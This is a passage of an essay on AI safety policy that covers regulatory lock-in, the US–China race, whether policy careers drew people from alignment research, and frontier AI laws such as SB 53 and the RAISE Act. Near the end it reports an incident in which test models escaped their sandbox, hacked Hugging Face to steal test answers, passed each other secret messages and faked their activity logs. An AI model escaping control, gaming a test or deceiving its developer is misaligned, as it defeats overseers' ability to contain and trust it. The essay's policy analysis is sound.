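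He may have overestimated how close governments were to acting. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a White House report's conclusion that fears of superintelligence "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI". Open Philanthropy still repeated the worry when it funded CSET in 2019. The funder has since revised some of its views, and Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* advises readers to prefer its newer work.

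It is harder to find an alignment researcher making this argument in full. Russell thought a law requiring safe AI would be empty, but he favoured other early rules. Grace had heard people argue that regulators know too little about advanced AI to get the results they want, but she didn't say who. She replied that rules made in ignorance are quite good at slowing things down.

### Why some rules outlast their reasons

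Lock-in happens when a rule, or a way of framing a problem, persists after better knowledge would call for a different one. The rule may have been sensible when legislators adopted it. A bad rule isn't necessarily locked in, because legislators may notice the mistake and repeal it.

Barnett later wrote, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, that he could hardly name a technology that society clearly regulates too little. He therefore expected advocates of AI regulation to push it past the best level. This objection doesn't depend on lock-in, because excessive regulation would do harm even if governments could easily reverse it.

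Lock-in affects how long a mistaken rule does harm. Suppose the rule does one unit of harm a year. If legislators have a 50 percent chance of correcting it each year, it lasts two years on average and does two units of harm. If they have a 5 percent chance, it lasts 20 years on average and does 20 units. An objector who relies on lock-in therefore has to show that an early rule would probably be wrong and that governments would be slow to fix it.

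Several things can make them slow:

- An agency that enforces a rule hires staff and organises its work around the rule's categories. Its officials know those categories best and may lose their jobs if the rule goes.
- Lawyers, auditors and consultants earn money by helping companies comply. Large companies that have already paid for compliance may also want to keep a rule that burdens smaller competitors.
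- Courts decide what the words of a law mean, and later courts follow their decisions. Companies then design products and sign contracts on that basis, so a small amendment can disrupt a great deal.
- Voters may come to see support for a rule as a sign of which side someone is on. A politician who proposes changing it then looks disloyal, whatever the evidence.

American internet law has some of these features. A 1996 statute shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. A federal appeals court interpreted it broadly the next year, other courts did the same, and an industry grew up relying on it. By 2022, politicians in both parties had called for changes, but the law was still largely intact. The Stanford panel credited early decisions about liability and speech with helping to make the internet commercially viable, so a rule that is hard to reverse isn't always a mistake.

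AI100 also drew on a study of how five countries regulate privacy. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there were more likely to hire privacy professionals and take responsibility for privacy. The countries differ in many ways besides their privacy laws, and the study didn't measure how hard the rules were to repeal. Still, it suggests a legislator worried about outdated definitions could require disclosure and leave the technical details open.

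### The cost of waiting

Supporters of early action replied that waiting can also make later change harder. Brundage had argued that views and interests are less fixed while a technology is young. The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in 1980. People can't foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and by the time they can, it has become hard to change.

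One commenter on Grace's essay illustrated this with genetically modified crops and fossil fuels. Governments could restrict the crops with little immediate economic harm because the crops were new, whereas fossil fuels are harder to restrict because most of the economy already uses them. If businesses come to depend on AI in the same way, a government that waits for better knowledge may be unable to act on it without serious economic harm.

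Companies make the decisions that governments put off, such as what to test, what to publish and when a product is ready, and they try to keep that freedom. According to the Stanford panel, Google, Facebook and Amazon lobbied against being officially designated critical infrastructure because they thought it would make regulation more likely. The panel also warned that officials without enough training might "simply take the word of industry technologists".

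A rule can also carry an expiry date. Suppose the mistaken rule with a 5 percent yearly chance of correction lapses after five years unless legislators renew it. If they never renewed it, it would last about 4.5 years on average instead of 20. If they renewed it out of habit four times out of five, it would last about 12. How much expiry dates help therefore depends on how seriously legislators take the reviews, and they put good rules at risk along with bad ones. The Stanford panel said governments would need to keep re-evaluating their policies in light of evidence from systems in use, though it didn't propose automatic expiry.

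Regulators may also have to start regulating AI to learn how to do it. The panel's first recommendation was that every level of government acquire technical expertise in AI. An agency that collects accident reports or inspects test results gains knowledge it can't get by waiting. Waiting had settled little by 2021, when AI100's new edition of the Stanford study found "few easy answers" about which policies to enact or who should regulate.

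These replies are stronger for modest reporting and testing rules than for a detailed licensing system. An agency, a compliance industry and the courts would build much more around a licensing system before anyone knew whether its categories made sense.

### Public fear and the national race

In the September 2021 chat, Yudkowsky predicted that people who were afraid of AI would not necessarily want everyone to stop building it. They might instead decide that it had to be a government project, because they saw governments as "the good guys". Opportunistic officials could then conclude "that's why We must have Our AGI first". He thought a government project would be much harder to improve than DeepMind.

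He said he didn't want to dismiss the whole idea of arousing public concern. But he objected that it would work only if the public reacted exactly as its organisers wanted, and that the organisers had no plan for what would happen after that. He thought public fear was powerful and didn't move "in the smart direction".

One guest pointed out that public opposition had probably slowed the genetic modification of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public had rejected even beneficial forms of it and driven the science into other countries. This is a fair example of a blunt reaction, but it doesn't fit his prediction about a race very well. Many governments responded to fears of designer babies by restricting the technology instead of hurrying to produce their own. Someone who wants to stop AGI would hope for roughly the same response.

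Yudkowsky objected to a blunt reaction because he wanted at least one careful project to survive, in case somebody found a way to align AGI. Another guest said the chance that frightened people would make such a project impossible was not close to 100 percent. The disagreement depends on how long the world can wait for AGI. A crude public taboo would be acceptable if it could wait for decades, but if somebody will build AGI soon regardless, the taboo might stop the developer most likely to do it safely.

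Nuclear technology fits his prediction better. A commenter on Grace's essay observed that the world had held back nuclear power while doing comparatively little to hinder nuclear weapons. If AI followed the same pattern, the public would lose useful products while armies kept building the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe.

Silence might not have prevented a race, though. The American chip restrictions on China came before any mass movement against AI. Ferguson (2026) describes a barely controlled race between the two superpowers, but officials can want to beat a rival for economic and military reasons even when the public isn't frightened. Yudkowsky also thought some people in national security might be able to help by persuading their foreign counterparts that running a stolen AGI was as dangerous as a full nuclear launch.

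### Restraint that binds only the careful

Scott Alexander gave the best-known account of the remaining two fears in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay of 8 August 2022 that most readers know as "Why Not Slow AI Progress?". He asked readers to imagine people from oil companies and environmental campaigners going to the same parties. He thought AI was in a similar situation, since two of the largest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two leading companies.

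Alexander argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those "most capable of feeling shame", which in 2022 he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders had second thoughts or their employees quit, companies such as Facebook and Salesforce would catch up. He asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. He thought OpenAI would probably be willing to try whatever safety measures researchers had developed by then, even if that required some sacrifice, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

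Whether delay helps depends on how much a careful developer lowers the risk compared with extra years of research. Suppose OpenAI would have a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in 2040, and Facebook would have a 60 percent chance with the same knowledge. Waiting for Facebook to build the system in 2044 would be safer only if the four extra years of research lowered its risk by more than 20 percentage points, or 5 points a year. Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates and that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, in which case just over two-thirds of a point a year would be enough.

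Pessimists about alignment have the least reason to share this fear. A careful company can use only the safety measures that exist, and if none of them work, it will fail just as a careless company would. In that case, slowing the careful company down would mainly give everyone a few more years to live.

A law can bind everyone in a country, including people who feel no shame. Alexander considered several laws that might slow the whole industry, including limits on the data that companies use for training. He imagined a coalition of algorithmic fairness advocates, anti-technology conservatives, trade unions and civil libertarians. A commenter on Grace's essay doubted that such a coalition would ask for the right thing, since privacy campaigners who considered an AI takeover absurd would demand privacy rules rather than a limit on the size of models.

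Rohin Shah is the only alignment researcher known to have stated this fear under his own name in the exchange over Grace's essay. He thought even a well-meant law might restrict the wrong companies. If the public demanded limits on computing power for companies building AGI, the limits might apply to companies with AGI safety teams but not to those that denied the risk and described their products as powerful tools. A law that applied to every training run above a certain size would close that loophole, but one commenter guessed that banning runs that cost more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because researchers would put more effort into finding better methods.

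Alexander considered China the biggest problem, since American laws don't apply there. He thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach. When he told AI policy researchers this, they asked whether it would be harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

He later came to think that ordinary safety rules would make little difference to the contest with China. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect is too small for anyone to be sure whether it helps or hurts. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and that safety rules add at most 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training, which would reduce the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. The reply objects that rules also slow an organisation down by making its people spend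 more time coordinating, which the estimate of training costs leaves out. Neither argument applies to a halt, which could use up any lead if only one country observed it.

### Allies inside the companies

Alexander also argued that safety researchers had a sort of alliance with the companies and would lose a lot by ending it. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the newest models. They might also cooperate on temporary measures. He knew of one group trying to get the companies to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Demis Hassabis had sometimes said he might slow DeepMind down as it approached superintelligence.

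He also worried about AI researchers outside the companies, including students and academics, who might one day work on safety. He thought most of them were neutral or mildly favourable toward it. If safety advocates tried to shut down AI research, these researchers might come to see them as enemies of their way of life, as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Karnofsky had worried about the same reaction in 2016. He asked 35 AI researchers outside his circle to talk, making a particular effort to find critics, and spoke to 25. He met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, though a few prominent researchers he thought might be sceptical declined to talk. Most of those he spoke to had spent little time on the question. This suggests that opinion was still unsettled and that a clumsy campaign could have done some damage, but the conversations can't show how researchers would have reacted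 to a campaign for regulation.

The alliance also had drawbacks. One reader of a discussion of Grace's essay said that when a company warns about AI and then releases a product without solving the problem, outsiders suspect that it is insincere or is knowingly risking disaster. Safety researchers who depend on that company for money and access may come under the same suspicion, and they have a personal reason to put off any conflict. The argument for keeping allies also applies indefinitely, because the companies will always have something to offer, and it will usually be worth more as their models become more powerful.

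Alexander knew that the alliance had a poor record. People worried about safety had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that Google was taking away DeepMind's independence. He said informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had already gone the same way, and he considered it "probably only a matter of time". Yet he called the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim". He preferred regulation that the companies would accept, such as a law allowing only three large companies to do AGI research, and only slowly. As "a sort-of-libertarian" he hated the idea, but was prepared to go along with it.

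Readers thought Scott Alexander opposed slowing AI, which he denied. In September 2022 he described *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an overview of different opinions. In March 2023, in *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against slowing down. He said he had grown tired of essays that called for a slowdown without any specifics and had wanted to move the discussion forward, but people had instead begun writing essays that blamed him for the lack of progress.

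He had looked for specifics in the new field of AI policy and hadn't found many. When he asked people in the field what the plan was, they said they thought somebody else was working on it, or that it might be a secret. He respected them and thought they had a very hard job. He ended his essay by referring interested readers to the 80,000 Hours guide to policy careers and asking them, "If you ever figure out the plan, let me know."

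## The concern that policy careers took people from alignment research

Some of the readers Alexander sent to the policy guide might otherwise have become alignment researchers, and the fourth objection was that the field couldn't spare them. Only a few dozen people were working on a problem that the objectors thought could kill everyone, so losing even five of them to think tanks would have been serious.

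The concern applies only to people who could have done useful alignment research and would have done it if they had not entered policy. Alignment loses a researcher when a mathematician turns down a post at MIRI to go to Washington, but not when a lawyer joins CSET. Many cases are less clear. A computer science student who chooses policy might have done good alignment research, or might have taken an ordinary software job. Even a talented and willing student would have needed somebody to hire and supervise them.

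Alignment researchers made parts of this argument under their own names. Rohin Shah thought his own time was better spent making AI safe than slowing it down. Yudkowsky thought that ten more people like Paul Christiano might make a difference, which implies that losing even one such person would hurt. Neither said that policy work was draining the field. Researchers may have been blunter in private, but it is hard to know how many were.

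### What the career guides asked for

The career advice of 2017 gave the objectors some grounds for concern. Brundage called a move from AI research into policy "particularly exciting". Few people in policy had strong technical backgrounds, and he thought someone who did could sometimes influence AI more by changing what a company or government did than by working on separate technical projects. But such people were scarce in alignment research too, so both fields could use the same argument to recruit the same person.

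But Brundage was addressing AI researchers in general, few of whom worked on alignment. If someone who had been making AI more capable took his advice, alignment research lost nothing. He also wanted people from political science, law and economics, and considered national security experts underrepresented.

Carrick Flynn had been the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year when he wrote *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, which he has since marked as no longer endorsed. He wanted people who knew Mandarin or Chinese politics, international relations, law, forecasting or quantitative social science, and people who had worked at a high level in diplomacy or defence. Most of this expertise was of little use in alignment research. He also warned that the field had too few institutions to absorb most applicants, however talented.

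Flynn thought the greatest need was for "disentanglement research", which meant turning vague, tangled questions into ones that other researchers could study. His model for this work was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Flynn thought the skill was rare and hard to spot in advance, and he urged anyone who had it to get in touch even if they were reluctant to interrupt their current work. Such people might well have been useful to alignment research, which also needed progress on badly defined questions. If policy careers took anyone the alignment field badly needed, it was probably someone like this, but the Oxford institute had room for very few of them.

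80,000 Hours published career guides to both alignment research and AI policy. In its profile *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, it presented policy work as necessary in addition to technical research. In 2023 it revised its 2019 guide to American policy, now called *Working in US AI policy*, but still wanted many people to prepare for such work. According to its announcement, it consulted senior US officials, other federal employees and congressional staffers, among others. They were well placed to describe policy jobs, but less well placed to judge what alignment research would lose if a good researcher took one.

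### A hundred people entering policy

Suppose 100 people enter AI policy and 10 of them would otherwise have done alignment research. The proportional loss depends on how many people already work in the technical field. The table shows those 10 as a percentage of three field sizes: 50 people, the top of the early guess of 20 to 50; 300, an estimate for 2022; and 600, an estimate for 2025.

| Policy entrants who would otherwise have done alignment research | Field of 50 | Field of 300 | Field of 600 |
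|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 10 in 100 | 20% | 3% | 2% |
| 30 in 100 | 60% | 10% | 5% |

The column for a field of 50 overstates the early danger, because AI policy wasn't recruiting 100 such people at the time. If one in ten of the five core researchers at Dafoe's centre in 2018 would otherwise have done alignment research, the loss was equivalent to half an alignment researcher. Each departure mattered most in the early years, but there were few policy jobs to leave for then.

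By 2025 there were about 500 people in non-technical AI safety work. If one in ten of them would otherwise have been technical researchers, the technical field was missing 50 people, or about 8 percent of its size. At three in ten, it was missing 150, or a quarter. The objection is therefore weak if most people in policy came from law, politics and the civil service, and fairly strong if a large minority could have done technical work and wanted to.

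### The argument for moving more people

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued in "Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time" that too few alignment researchers were changing jobs. A few months earlier, they had been urging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. They now estimated that about 80 percent of alignment researchers were trying to solve alignment directly, and recommended that only about half should. In a field of 300, that would move 90 people into trying to delay AGI, make companies more worried about it, or give companies specific ways to reduce the risk.

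Few of these jobs were in government. The three suggested designing tests for dangerous abilities, demonstrating alignment failures in existing systems, and holding conferences for researchers from competing companies. They acknowledged that they had less experience with people who worked on governance. Much of the work they proposed still required technical skill, but it took people away from trying to solve alignment.

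They argued mainly that one person who delays AGI gives extra time to every alignment researcher. A commenter called Emrik put this as a formula. Suppose AGI is t years away and n researchers of equal ability are working on alignment. One of them can contribute t years of research by staying. If that person instead delays AGI by d years, the whole group gains n × d years of research. Delay is therefore the better choice if

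d > t/n.

If there are 300 alignment researchers and AGI is ten years away, someone who leaves alignment research for policy has to delay AGI by only about 12 days to make up for the research they would have done. Emrik had never changed their mind so much over a single sentence, but later became less optimistic about the idea.

In a comment on the copy that Akash Wasil posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch drew the opposite conclusion from the numbers. With perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people making AI more capable, he expected work to slow AI to be, on average, 100 times less efficient than alignment research. He therefore thought a person would need to be about 100 times better at slowing AI to justify switching.

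The two calculations are consistent. If 30,000 people contribute equally to progress, cancelling out one person's work for ten years delays AGI by about three hours. To delay it by 12 days, a person has to cancel out the work of 100 people. Someone who gives talks at AI companies is unlikely to do that, but a campaign for a law might, because a law can affect thousands of developers at once. By Emrik's formula, a campaign that employed 30 former alignment researchers for ten years would break even if it delayed AGI by one year. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of causing that delay, it would break even if it employed three researchers.

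The formula treats every year of research as equally valuable. Larsen and his co-authors thought a year gained just before AGI would be worth more, because the field would be larger and researchers might have AI assistants that made their work five to ten times as valuable. One commenter pointed out that early research also has an advantage, because a good idea can make everyone who learns it more productive for years. Losing a researcher in 2017 could therefore have meant losing more than that person's own output.

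### Who could be spared

Larsen and colleagues wanted the best alignment researchers to stay in alignment research. They thought it plausible that these researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one, and that typical researchers could do more good by giving the best ones extra time. They thought many typical participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, could write a useful paper demonstrating a known problem but could not make a major conceptual advance.

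If they were right, the number of people who choose policy is a poor guide to how much the field loses. Suppose that 3 researchers in a field of 300 each do as much as 50 ordinary ones. The field then produces as much as 447 ordinary researchers would. If ten ordinary people choose policy instead of joining, the loss equals about 2 percent of that output. If one of the ten would have been exceptional, it equals about 13 percent. If the ten are drawn at random from a similar pool, the chance that at least one would have been exceptional is about 10 percent.

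The plan depends on knowing whom to keep. Larsen and his co-authors thought 6 to 12 months of trying was often enough to show whether somebody had a reasonable chance of becoming exceptional, but that it was extremely hard to tell which of the top 10 percent of junior researchers would do so. Someone who goes straight into policy never spends even those first months trying. People who might be suited to alignment research therefore have a good reason to try it before choosing policy, though this applies much less to a lawyer or a diplomat.

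Several commenters objected to moving so many people. One, habryka, considered such work among the best options for himself, but thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the advice. He feared that a community devoted to something like political advocacy would "very quickly go insane", because its members would be tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain power. He thought that especially young people shouldn't spend their first few years in the field persuading others. He also thought that telling people about AGI's potential power mostly made them want to help build it.

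Besides losing the people who leave, a community that organises itself around winning arguments could impair the judgement of those who stay. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo raised a similar worry when he compared alignment with climate activism. He thought activists had done well at getting money for renewable energy, but that alignment research was much harder to speed up, partly because funding was less of a bottleneck. He therefore thought it might be a mistake to trade a culture of trying to understand the situation clearly for more successful activism. Neither he nor habryka measured such a change, and counting researchers would not reveal it.

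A third commenter came closer to the original complaint. He estimated that nearly half of the alignment community was already buying time, while the post had put the share at 20 percent. He was using the post's broad definition, which covered safety staff at AI companies and people who built safety benchmarks or demonstrated failures. He thought there was too much of this work, and that it would be bad for alignment if its strongest experimental researchers stopped working on it. The difference between the estimates depended largely on which work was counted as alignment research, a problem that affects every headcount.

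Others worried more about the effect on policy than on alignment. One sceptic thought anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably unsuited to high-stakes strategy work, and feared an influx of people who understood neither field. Another commenter, TW123, shared some of that concern but thought that the community must not neglect policy and that inexperienced people had to start somewhere.

### Money and headcounts

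At the start of the governance turn, technical work was getting most of the new money. In AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on risks from superintelligence. He left out short-term policy work. For companies, he estimated the number of safety researchers and assumed each cost $300,000 a year. By his count, spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2016, while total spending doubled, budgets for AI strategy grew by only about 20 percent.

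By Farquhar's figures, there were few technical researchers at the end of 2016. MIRI had seven research fellows, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain had one or two at most. Several key researchers had recently moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI. They probably still worked on safety, but AI Impacts noted that such moves could increase recorded spending per person about tenfold without a matching increase in output.

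The balance of funding may have changed in 2019 with CSET's first grant, which averaged $11 million a year. 80,000 Hours' profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put all spending on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020 at around $50 million. But a large policy grant didn't necessarily take money from alignment. The same funder paid for both fields, and money can't replace a missing researcher if nobody suitable is available.

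Stephen McAleese made the most detailed headcounts. In 2022 he estimated that the equivalent of about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he put the figures at about 600 and 500. He listed organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and guessed how many people at each worked on safety. His technical category includes work outside alignment, such as making models harder to misuse.

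Technical work therefore accounted for 75 percent of the field in 2022 and about 55 percent in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled over those three years, so the falling share does not by itself show that policy drew people away from alignment research. About 40 percent of the people on each of McAleese's 2025 lists worked at organisations founded in 2023 or later, so both sides were growing quickly.

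McAleese's earlier forecast provides a rough test of whether policy drew many people away from technical research. Based on growth up to 2022, his model predicted 484 technical researchers in 2025. He counted 604, even though non-technical work had expanded much faster in the meantime. If policy had taken large numbers of people from technical research, the count should have fallen short of the forecast. The test is imperfect because he included more organisations the second time, and public interest in AI after 2022 probably brought new people into both fields. Technical research might have grown even faster without competition from policy.

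Commenters found other problems with the data. McAleese assumed that every organisation had always been as large as it is now, so his model overestimates the totals for early years. One commenter remembered at most 30 people doing research on catastrophic AI risk in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. A third noticed that new data kept raising the estimates for earlier years, and suggested that the 2025 count might also be too low. The growth figures are more believable than any single year's total, but some of the apparent growth may come from finding people who were already in the field.

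The non-technical list also includes many people who probably would never have done alignment research. It includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute and 10 at its American counterpart. Another 30 work at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which focus mainly on how AI affects society today. A civil servant who moves from another department to the European AI Office adds one to the non-technical total without taking anyone from alignment research.

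More recent estimates vary widely. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated from AI companies' staffing that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes an 80,000 Hours estimate that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from AGI. Both may be reasonable, because the second covers more organisations and more kinds of work.

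AI companies may have drawn more people away from alignment research than policy careers did. One commenter on McAleese's analysis estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety researchers. A skilled programmer who decided against alignment research was probably more likely to join a company than a government. habryka complained that people who joined AI companies to gain influence over them had mainly helped build AGI faster.

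### People who switched

Alignment research was a small field, and some of its experienced researchers did leave for policy. Thomas Larsen followed his own advice and in 2023 helped found the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had led alignment research at DeepMind, went to Britain's institute to direct its research. MIRI also turned from research to advocacy.

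But not all of them may have been losses to technical work. Governments hired Christiano and Irving for their technical knowledge, and the British institute also employs alignment researchers. With about 50 technical staff, it is the largest employer on McAleese's technical list, ahead of Anthropic with 40. Those jobs exist because a government decided to act on AI. Jade Leung moved in roughly the opposite direction from Irving. She studied AI governance at Oxford and worked on it at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer.

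The evidence supports the view that both fields grew together better than the view that policy took many people from alignment research. It doesn't rule out a small loss, or the loss of a few people who would have been unusually good at alignment. A better test would compare people who narrowly won places on policy fellowships with people who narrowly missed them. If, three years later, 12 percent of those who missed out were doing alignment research and only 2 percent of the winners were, then each 100 places had taken about ten researchers from alignment. Supervisors could then judge how good those ten were, and a similar study of alignment fellowships could show how many people would have gone into policy without them.

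## Whether rules since 2023 have had anything to enforce

Since 2023, companies and governments have adopted the first detailed rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These rules provide a practical test of the first objection. Most people on both sides of the earlier argument accepted that outsiders could not verify the safety of a very capable model, but they disagreed about whether a rule could be useful before somebody learned how to do that.

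### What developers have to do

The first rules came from the companies themselves. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. A framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company promises to test its models against the thresholds and to add safeguards when a model reaches one. The company itself runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

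The European Union's AI Act made similar practices a legal duty. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers must evaluate these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models and their hardware from attack, and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Under the code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and judges whether its model stays within that limit. The duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

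California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how they set thresholds, use outside assessors, and protect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unreleased models. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, and normally send it a quarterly summary of the risks from models they use internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page provides a confidential channel for both.

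A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is a clever way around the missing standard. The legislature didn't have to decide what makes a model safe, because an official can compare what a company did with what it promised. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate" safeguards, so the law also gives companies a reason to be vague. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of these developers.

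The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 copies most of this. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that even the quarterly summaries of internal risks match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists differences that include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and a regulator with broad power to write further rules. The New York State Senate's text also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, which should leave less room for vague promises.

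| Duty | Company frameworks | EU Article 55 and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Framework, usually with some test results | Documents for EU regulators | Public framework and model reports; confidential summaries of internal risks | As in California but in more detail, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Testing | Against the company's own thresholds | Evaluations, including adversarial tests | Company describes its methods and summarises results | As in California |
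| Security | Stronger protection above some thresholds | Adequate protection of model and hardware | Company describes how it protects unreleased weights | As in California |
| Incident reporting | Varies | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Proof of safety | None; company judges its own safeguards | None; under the code, company judges whether the risk is acceptable | None | None |
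| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary, but California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The objectors would have predicted the table's row for proof of safety. They also predicted that officials would fall back on measurable quantities, and both state laws use computing power and revenue to decide whom to cover. But the rest of the table lists many duties that an outsider could check, at least in principle, without knowing what a safe model looks like.

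### Stricter duties that legislators dropped

California and New York both considered going further. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would have required companies to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to undergo annual outside audits, and to maintain a way to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it. An early version of Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also required audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law has no audit requirement. According to a later committee analysis, the maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

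New York came closest to requiring developers to make their models safe. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the original RAISE Act imposed two duties that went beyond transparency. Developers had to put in place appropriate safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and they could not release a model that would create such a risk. When Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The version she signed the following March contains neither duty.

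Hochul's complaint closely resembles what Russell had said about a law requiring AI to be "safe and controllable". There is no agreed way to measure which risks are unreasonable. But that doesn't explain everything legislators removed. An auditor needs no theory of safety to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and California dropped the audits anyway. The stricter duties had also faced opposition from OpenAI and other large technology companies, which argued that SB 1047 would chill the AI economy.

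### An incident that companies may not have had to report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of two models, one of them unreleased, in a closed computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet, and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

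It isn't clear that any state law required OpenAI to say so. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the event with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois all use. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the catastrophic-risk condition would be the hardest to satisfy. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

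Later that month Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an inquiry into the incident. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left each other secret messages, some 700 had joined the attack, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs make it easier to argue that the models deceived OpenAI, but they don't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased, because there is no agreed way to measure that either.

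Critics of the objection had given reporting requirements as an example of rules that need no theory of safety. California's reporting rule needs one anyway, because the duty to report depends on how dangerous the event was. Arnold and Llerena pointed out that this is backwards, since officials need the report to judge the danger.

The law's wording can be fixed. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to cover conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Investigators can usually tell from computer logs whether such conduct occurred. But the request came in the last days of the legislative session. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with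 Scott Singer as lead writer, still listed better information on serious incidents among California's needs.

OpenAI's own framework offered another way to hold the company to account. Its highest level for cybersecurity, "critical", covers models that can carry out sophisticated attacks by themselves. Fortune (2026) asked Tyler Johnson, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, whether the escaped models had reached that level, and he answered, "I think a plain reading of it would say yes." OpenAI did not answer the same question. In August it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the critical level, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). The framework therefore affected OpenAI's actions once the company decided that it applied.

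California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the hack. He might have a case if the July models were already at the critical level and OpenAI had not taken the precautions its framework required. Beyond that, enforcement is hard to judge, because the state exempts incident reports from its public records law and its first summary of them is due in January 2027. The chair of the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

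### What a clean test record can show

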